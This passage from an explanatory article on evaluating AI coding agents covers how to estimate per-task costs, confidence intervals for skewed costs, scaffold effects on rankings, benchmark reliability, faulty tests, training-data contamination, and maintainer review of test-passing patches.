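Without caching, it would cost 35 cents. An attempt with 80 turns would cost 21 cents, almost three times as much as one with 40. From turn 137, each request would have more than 272,000 input tokens, so its input would cost twice as much and its output 1.5 times as much.

The type of token that adds most to the cost differs between models. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), output made up 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51 percent of the cost across 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that cache reads cost the most for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who logs all four token counts can recompute the cost whenever prices change.

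Containers and human review add to the cost of tokens. Claude Opus 5 took under ten minutes per Verified task, so a container rented at 10 cents an hour would add less than 2 cents per attempt. Storing the container images costs extra. Human review is far more expensive. If a developer earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each patch, that adds $10 per patch. On a benchmark, tests check the patches, but a team that uses the agent on its own code has to pay for the review.

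### A few attempts make up much of the bill

Costs are skewed to the right, meaning that most attempts are fairly cheap and a few are very expensive. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, measured this on 30 competition maths problems. These were single model calls, not agent runs, but the cost of every call is known:

| Model | Median | Mean | 95% interval for the mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
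| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.018 | $0.023 | $0.017–0.030 | $0.089 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.041 | $0.070 | $0.044–0.101 | $0.533 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0.105 | $0.216 | $0.112–0.367 | $1.989 |

A budget has to be based on the mean cost of an attempt, even though the median describes a typical one. Claude Fable 5's 30 calls cost $6.47 in total, and a single problem accounted for 31 percent of that. Multiplying the median cost by 30 would give only $3.14. Successive halving needed $478 to reach its target on Verified Mini when Srinivasan and Menzies estimated agents' costs from medians, and $354 when they used means.

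Coding agents also tend to cost more when they fail. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on all 500 Verified tasks. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. In the more expensive attempts, agents kept viewing and editing the same files, which suggests that they rarely stop when a task is hopeless.

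Two attempts at the same task can differ in cost by a factor of up to 30, but the most expensive of four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Costs vary more between tasks. When Smékal predicted a new task's cost from four others, the typical error was 161 percent, and a single cheap attempt at the new task reduced it to 36 percent. An evaluator with a fixed budget can therefore estimate the average cost better by running new tasks than by repeating old ones, and the same is true for success rates.

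### Intervals for 30 to 50 tasks

The textbook confidence interval for a mean works poorly when costs are skewed. If a sample happens to contain no long attempts, its mean and standard deviation are both low, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is too low.

A better choice is to work with logarithms. If the logs of the costs are roughly symmetric, with mean ȳ and standard deviation s, the 95 percent interval for the log of the average cost is

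ȳ + s²/2 ± t√(s²/n + s⁴/(2(n − 1))),

where t is about 2 for samples of this size. The term s²/2 converts the typical cost into the average cost. Suppose 50 attempts have a typical cost of $1.98 and s is 1. The estimated average is then 1.98 × e^0.5, or $3.26, and the interval runs from $2.30 to $4.62. For a 500-task benchmark, that means a total of $1,150 to $2,310. With 30 tasks, the interval for the average widens to $2.06–5.16.

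The bootstrap doesn't assume that costs follow a distribution of any particular shape. Moon used it for the intervals in the table above, resampling whole problems so that a problem's repeated calls stayed together. For Claude Fable 5, the interval extends almost 50 percent farther above the estimate than below it. But the bootstrap has the same weakness here as with success rates. It can't account for extreme costs missing from the sample, so its intervals tend to be too narrow when the sample is small and skewed.

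No formula can fully correct for rare, expensive runs that are missing from the sample. Suppose one task in 50 sends the agent into a $50 loop and every other task costs $1. The true average is $1.98, but 36 percent of random 50-task samples from a large benchmark contain no loop, and an evaluator with such a sample would estimate an average of $1 with no uncertainty. For 30 to 50 tasks, the logarithmic interval is a reasonable default if a plot of the log costs looks symmetric. Otherwise, the evaluator can use the bootstrap. With either method, the evaluator should also report the highest cost observed.

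Moon's intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.75 to 1.65 times the mean. If agents' costs vary as much, estimating the average cost to within 25 percent requires 35 to 170 tasks.

Running two agents on the same tasks makes them easier to compare, but a few expensive attempts can still determine the result. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 once with reasoning effort set to high and once with the default, which is also high according to the documentation. The mean cost was 15 percent higher with the explicit setting, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The medians differed by only 2 percent, so most of the gap came from the expensive calls. The cause is unclear because the calls with the explicit setting also always came first in the queue.

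### Spending caps and missing records

Many evaluations stop an attempt when it reaches a spending limit, so the data don't show the full cost of the most expensive attempts. In the example with an average of $3.26, a $20 cap would stop 1 percent of attempts and lower the average by 3 percent, while a $5 cap would stop 18 percent and lower it by 26 percent.

The capped average correctly estimates the agent's cost with that cap but underestimates its cost without one. The measured success rate may also be lower than it would be without the cap, because some of the stopped attempts might have succeeded. The report should therefore include the number of stopped attempts.

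Caps can also make a comparison uneven. *Robo-SWE* (2026), a set of 236 repair tasks from robot software, limits agents in the Claude Code scaffold to $20 per attempt but gives no such limit for those in Codex. Its cost averages also leave out attempts with missing cost records, which biases the averages downwards if long attempts are more likely to lack records, but not if records are missing at random.

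### Cost per solved task

A buyer usually cares about the cost of a solved task, not of an attempt. Dividing the total bill by the number of solved tasks gives

cost per solved task = mean cost per attempt / success rate.

The cost per solved task is the cost per task divided by the success rate. At Ndzomga's median of $3.26 per task on Verified Mini and a success rate of 60 percent, it is 3.26/0.6 = $5.43. An agent that solves nothing has no finite cost per solved task.

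Both the cost and the success rate are uncertain, and they are related if failures cost more. For n tasks with one attempt each, the squared relative standard error is approximately

(s_c/c̄)²/n + (1 − p̂)/(n p̂) + 2(1 − p̂)(c_f − c_s)/(n c̄),

where c̄ is the mean cost, s_c the standard deviation of the costs, p̂ the success rate, and c_f and c_s the mean costs of failed and successful attempts. Suppose that over 50 tasks the standard deviation is $4.27, failures average $4.40 and successes $2.50. The three terms are 0.034, 0.013 and 0.009, and the square root of their sum is 0.24. Dividing and multiplying $5.43 by e^(1.96 × 0.24), or 1.6, gives an interval of about $3.40 to $8.70. An evaluator can also bootstrap whole tasks, keeping each task's cost and outcome together, and recompute the ratio each time.

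The ratio can make a weak agent look better than a stronger one if it leaves out the cost of checking patches. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and solves 30 percent of tasks has a token cost of $3.33 per solved task, compared with $5.43 for the stronger agent. If a developer reviews every patch at $10 each, the cost per solved task rises to $36.67 for the weak agent and $22.10 for the stronger one.

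### Errors in published costs

Published costs can be far from what a run would cost today. Srinivasan and Menzies recomputed the costs of 333 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from their token logs, using one standard price list. The published costs typically matched the recomputed ones, with a median ratio of 1.00, but some were far off.

The largest errors came from caching. In two runs of Anthropic models, the logs appear to count cached tokens twice. The published cost of one, a 50-task run on Verified Mini, was $489.29, which is 11.7 times the recomputed cost of $41.76. The other had a published cost of $1,789.67 and a recomputed cost of $180.13. This mistake is easy to make because some logs include cached tokens in the input total and others don't. In the 40-turn example above, charging all input at the full price and then adding the cached tokens again would raise the cost from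 7.5 to 40 cents.

Old prices caused a second group of discrepancies. The leaderboard had priced 16 runs with OpenAI's o3 at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the later prices of $2 and $8, these runs would cost a fifth as much.

The recomputed figures are also approximate. Where logs record cache use only for the whole run, Srinivasan and Menzies divided the cached tokens among tasks in proportion to each task's input. They also filled in missing task costs with the run's median, which is probably a little low for skewed data.

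Researchers' cost formulas need checking too. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's cached tokens at a tenth of the input price, but price them at a fifth in their printed formula.

### Hard tasks cost more

Tasks that are good for ranking agents can lead to a wrong cost estimate. On Verified Mini, Srinivasan and Menzies found that the 20 tasks with pass rates below 30 percent cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, while the 27 tasks with pass rates between 30 and 70 percent cost $2.59. The average over all 48 tasks was $3.31. Someone who runs only the 27 mid-range tasks and multiplies their average by 48 would estimate $124 for one attempt at every task, but the actual cost is $159.

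To measure this bias, Srinivasan and Menzies simulated evaluations at a tenth of the full cost. The table gives the median ratio of estimated to true cost.

| Source of the cost estimate | Verified Mini | USACO | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range tasks only | 0.796 | 0.986 | 0.822 | 0.834 |
| Random tasks | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.909 | 0.933 |
| Mid-range tasks, plus a separate random sample for cost | 1.006 | 1.007 | 0.848 | 1.037 |

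On Verified Mini, estimates from the mid-range tasks understated the cost by 20.4 percent. Using a separate random sample to estimate cost removed the bias there, but not on SciCode. Skewness may be part of the reason, since most small samples miss the rare expensive attempts, so the median estimate is too low even if the average estimate is correct.

An evaluator who wants to keep the mid-range tasks can instead add a few random tasks from outside the band and weight each group's average cost by its share of the benchmark's tasks. On Verified Mini, the 27 mid-range tasks cost an average of $2.59 and the other 21 about $4.23, so the weighted average is 27/48 × 2.59 + 21/48 × 4.23, or $3.31.

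Developers' estimates of difficulty are less useful for predicting cost. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.32 between annotators' time estimates and token use on Verified. Models' predictions of their own token use don't help much either, because they had correlations of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low.

### Effort, scaffolds and token prices

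A cost estimate applies only to the settings under which the agent ran. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasoning effort of eight models and compared costs on the tasks that each model solved at every effort level. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest effort to $1.24 at the highest. Extra reasoning within each call explains only part of the increase, because the agent also made almost twice as many model calls and its input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

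Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Sun and colleagues ran each coding task only once per level, but other researchers found similar cost increases at higher effort. Smékal's typical cost per run rose from $0.117 at low effort to $0.561 at maximum. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 passed the same checks on one task at every effort level, while the cost rose from $1.00 at low to $4.37 at extra-high.

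The wording of a task affects cost less, but when Smékal cut full specifications to short user stories, the cost rose by 30 percent on average and by 115 percent on one of the five tasks. A team whose bug reports are shorter than the benchmark's may therefore pay more per task.

Changing the scaffold can affect cost more than changing the effort. Zhao and colleagues tested three small open models in six scaffolds and counted all tokens, including those from failed attempts. Across the scaffolds other than one that follows a fixed pipeline, tokens per solved task varied by a factor of 9 to 18 for the same model. Qwen3-Coder-Next used 4.8 million tokens per solved task in AutoCodeRover and 87.8 million in SWE-agent.

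The differences can be much smaller with a stronger model. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds, SPELL and mini-swe-agent. On SWE-bench Lite, mini-swe-agent solved 168 tasks to SPELL's 171 and cost 15.2 percent less. On Terminal-Bench, it cost 19.4 percent more but solved 44 tasks to SPELL's 36, so it was about 2 percent cheaper per solved task.

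A model with a lower token price can cost more to run, because models use very different numbers of tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight models on nine sets of questions. In 21.8 percent of the 252 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78 percent lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22 percent more over all nine sets, mainly because it used far more reasoning tokens. According to Moon, a later version of the study found the same result in about a third of 336 comparisons.

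Most of those questions needed only a single answer, but coding agents also differ widely in token use. On Verified, Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues found that 13 of their 18 combinations of small model and scaffold used more tokens per solved task than either GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold. This comparison is rough because they estimated the larger models' token counts from public transcripts. A small model that uses more tokens can still be cheaper if its price per token is low enough.

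## Which errors remain however many tasks are run?

Running more tasks reduces random error from the choice of tasks, but not errors that affect the whole benchmark. If a scaffold suits one model better than another, if the tests reject correct code, or if the solutions were in a model's training data, 500 tasks give the same distorted result as 50, with a narrower confidence interval. Such errors can be larger than the 13-point margin of a 50-task suite. In one study, agents' success rates were 24 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by whether project maintainers would have accepted the patch.

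### The same model in two scaffolds

In mid-2026, Terminal-Bench listed six models on version 2.1 both in a scaffold from the model's own developer and in Terminus 2, the benchmark maintainers' neutral scaffold:

| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% | +5.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | +2.7 |
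| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The first row shows the change that Conn reports as 5.1 points. GPT-5.5 narrowly beats Fable 5 when each runs in its developer's scaffold, but loses by 2.2 points when both run in Terminus 2. Both gaps are within the leaderboard's margins of 2 to 3 points, so this reversal could be due to chance. The reversal between the two Gemini models is harder to attribute to chance because the gaps are larger. Gemini 3 Pro trails its successor by 4.4 points in Gemini CLI and leads it by 4.1 in Terminus 2.

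Weaker models can be even more sensitive to the scaffold. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) measured 33 percent on that benchmark for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6 percent with a scaffold called Agentless. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two scaffolds, with 87.4 percent in Codex CLI according to Snorkel AI and 87.3 percent in Terminus 2 according to Vals AI.

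Some scaffolds also set or adjust the model's reasoning effort themselves, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* notes that evaluators can't always correct for this.

### Why extra tasks stop helping

To measure how much scaffolds matter, Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. The theory splits the variation in results into parts that come from models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations. It then asks how much of the variation is signal for a particular purpose:

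reliability = signal / (signal + error).

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and its square root is the correlation between measured and true scores.

Suppose the purpose is to rank language models regardless of scaffold, using t tasks and s scaffolds. The formula becomes

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(ts)).

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. MT is large if different models are good at different tasks, and MS is large if different models work better with different scaffolds. R is the remaining variance, including chance variation between attempts. A hard task or a generally better scaffold affects all models alike, so neither changes the ranking or appears in the formula.

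Adding tasks reduces only MT/t and R/(ts). With unlimited tasks, the error is still MS/s, and reliability can't exceed M/(M + MS/s).

For SWE-bench Verified Mini, Hardy and colleagues estimated that M makes up 14.2 percent of the total variance, MT 5.9 percent, MS 13.0 percent and R 10.6 percent. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is therefore

0.142 / (0.142 + 0.059/50 + 0.130 + 0.106/50) = 0.52.

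Other numbers of tasks and scaffolds give these values:

| Tasks | One scaffold | Two scaffolds | Four scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Ten tasks in each of two scaffolds rank models more reliably than any number of tasks in one.

A buyer who will use a particular model in a particular scaffold also wants to measure the scaffold's quality and its fit with the model, so these count as signal rather than error. All the remaining error shrinks as more tasks are run, and the reliability on Mini is 0.99.

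### Reliable for agents, less so for models

Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast on all nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
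| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Running unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by 0.01 on Mini and by 0.10 on TAU-bench Airline, the largest gain on any of the benchmarks. The figures for Mini differ slightly from the worked example because they are medians, while the variance shares are averages.

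The high reliability values for agents don't mean that every pair is in the right order. Like a rank correlation, reliability is high when the agents range from very weak to very strong. Srinivasan and Menzies still could not separate 40 percent of the pairs on Mini.

Scores are less reproducible than rankings. When an evaluation is meant to show that a model solves 60 percent of tasks, not just that it beats another model, the difficulty of the chosen tasks and the general quality of the scaffold both count as error. Measured this way, reliability was lower than for rankings on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several.

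### How far to trust these ceilings

Each benchmark in this study has only two or three scaffolds, which is very few for estimating how much scaffolds matter. On Mini, only two of the 24 models ran with both scaffolds, making 26 combinations in total. Hardy and colleagues also split the variance with four other statistical methods. Across the five methods, the ceiling for Mini with one scaffold ranges from 0.43 to 0.87.

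The same caution applies to their *inter-scaffold reliability*, which measures how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. The estimate is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard (95 percent interval 0.63 to 0.95) and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web (almost zero to 0.58).

One model can greatly change the reliability we calculate for a ranking from one scaffold. If we treat the developers' scaffolds in the Terminal-Bench scores above as a single alternative to Terminus 2, the reliability is about 0.70 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.96 without it.

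The formula implies that reliability has a ceiling, but its height on any one benchmark is very uncertain. The ceiling also depends on the models being compared. If they are all about equally good, M is small and reliability is low even on a well-built benchmark.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

Ranking models on agent work in general adds another source of error, because a model can be unusually good at one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues measured this by fitting a single statistical model to all nine benchmarks. Persistent differences between models had a variance of about 0.61. The next table shows the error in a ranking based on 126 tasks and one scaffold.

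| Source of error | Variance | All tasks from one benchmark | 14 from each of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Model and benchmark | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.030 |
| Model, benchmark and scaffold | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.034 |
| Model and task | 0.774 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Everything else | 3.290 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Total error | | 0.735 | 0.226 |

Reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.735) = 0.45 with one benchmark and 0.73 with nine. For a fixed number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues themselves project a rise from 0.44 to 0.75.

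About 14 tasks per benchmark would also have been enough to meet an example target in which the signal is 2.5 times the error, a reliability of 0.71. This would have cost $8,144 instead of over $47,000. The target comes from the range of 2 to 3 that laboratories use for the smallest amount of a substance they can detect, so it has no special meaning for benchmarks. Without CORE-Bench Hard, the remaining benchmarks no longer reach that range.

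Hardy and colleagues checked their model estimates against four outside benchmarks. The estimates agreed better with the outside rankings than plain average scores did (an average Kendall's tau of 0.79 against 0.46). But each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and every interval for the improvement included zero.

Pooling is the wrong choice for someone who only needs an agent to repair code, because the evaluation should detect unusual skill at code repair, and customer-service tasks would dilute that signal. Even coding suites can measure different things. Mini's ranking of models had a tau of only 0.12 with SciCode's and 0.03 with USACO's, which covers competitive programming. A better way to apply the idea is to take a few tasks from each of several repair suites or repositories.

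### Tests that reject correct code

A random subset contains faulty tests in roughly the same proportion as the full benchmark. Faulty tests are part of why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results in February 2026. Its announcement, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), classifies the flaws that engineers found when they audited 138 difficult tasks. In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description didn't mention. In 26, they were too wide and checked for extra features, and 7 tasks had other problems.

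One narrow test, from the code checker Pylint, imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that names the function something else fails. One wide test, from SymPy, comes from a change that resolved three issues, but the task describes only one of them.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16 percent of Verified, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Brand and Denain had estimated 5 to 10 percent. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid. The estimates differ partly because OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task and partly because people disagree about how much an agent should be able to guess.

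Other suites have similar problems. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding almost 30 percent of it broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. According to Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants*, version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some of these had instructions that didn't match the tests, some gave valid solutions too little time or memory, and some relied on outside software that had since changed.

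Faulty tasks do less harm in a paired comparison, because a task that both agents fail adds nothing to the difference between their scores. They do the most harm in subsets chosen for difficulty. A random sample of 50 tasks from Verified would contain about eight of the 82 known flawed ones, while 50 drawn from the audited group would contain about 30.

### Solutions in the training data

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

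OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change to a line of Django code, including the line number. This is strong evidence of contamination, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered or how many points that added to its score.

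More recent scores suggest the effect could be large. The leader on Vals AI's archived Verified leaderboard failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in September 2026, so it solved at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed. Some of the hidden requirements can be guessed, and better models may guess them more often. Another likely explanation is that the model had memorized the original fixes.

Contamination inflates the estimated success rate, and it distorts a comparison between two models if one has memorized more of the tasks. It is less of a problem for a developer who tests two prompts with the same model, since the memorized tasks are the same for both. Even then, those tasks don't help to compare the prompts, because the model solves them with either one.

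### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most projects apply. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that agents had written for 95 Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

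The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68 percent, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. After that adjustment, the agents' success rate was still 24.2 percentage points higher on average when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

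The reasons included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the reported problem. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar numbers of passing patches (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Ranking agents by test results can therefore give a different order from ranking them by usefulness.

The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent, so the gap could be about 17 to 30 points. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and newer models may do better.

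METR found little sign of the opposite error, where tests reject good patches. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because an agent's patch can be bad even when the test is unfair. With only 27 tasks, the true share with an acceptable failed patch could also be as high as 18 percent.

A small suite makes this problem easier to handle because someone can read every passing patch. If an agent passes 30 of 50 tasks and the developer would merge 18 of the patches, the success rate that matters is 36 percent. Reading the patches without knowing which agent wrote them keeps the comparison fair.

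### When agents solve nearly every task

A paired test compares two agents using only the tasks that one solves and the other fails, and a nearly solved benchmark has few of these. The top two agents on Vals AI's Verified leaderboard failed 15 and 18 tasks, so their results can differ on at most 33 of 500. A random sample of 50 tasks would include at most about three of these on average, roughly half the minimum needed for a significant result.

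The few tasks that still separate agents are more likely than the others to be faulty. Once agents can solve nearly all the fair tasks, their ranking depends increasingly on which agents guess or remember the faulty tasks' hidden requirements.

Differences between agents reappear on a harder suite. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. The best agents solved only about 34 percent of version 3.0 at its release. If the two agents get different results on 15 percent of tasks in version 2.1 and 20 percent in version 3.0, an evaluator would need about 480 tasks like those in version 2.1, but only about 90 like those in version 3.0, to detect the gap 80 percent of the time. However, version 3.0 has just 74 tasks, and each can cost far more to run.

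### A private suite or a public subset?

A team can avoid several of these problems by building tasks from its own repositories. If the code is private, models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. The tasks also resemble the team's own work much more closely than Verified's do. Brand and Denain note that half of Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and they doubt that scores on it carry over to closed-source code.

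The simplest way to make such tasks is to apply SWE-bench's method to the team's own merged changes. Someone also has to check that each description mentions everything the tests require. To create Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 remained. At that rate, a team would have to check about 100 changes to get 30 tasks, and OpenAI's later audit suggests that some of the 30 would still be flawed.

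If the purpose is to estimate an agent's success on a team's own code, 30 private tasks can be better than 200 public ones. For an agent with a success rate of 60 percent, the standard error is 8.9 points with 30 tasks and 3.5 with 200. The private suite therefore gives the better estimate if the public tasks overstate the agent's success on the team's code by more than about 8 points. METR's 24-point gap suggests that errors of this size are common, but a private suite removes that gap only if people review the patches instead of relying on tests alone.

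The public subset is often better for comparing two versions of an agent. Much of the overstatement affects both versions and cancels out, while 30 tasks can't produce a significant result unless the measured gap is at least 20 points. Public tasks also come with past results and with scores that other people can check.

A team that can afford both could use a public subset to choose between versions and a private suite to check the winner. It should run both sets of tasks in the scaffold it plans to use, and repeat the baseline runs whenever that scaffold is updated. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and it had to re-evaluate key models.
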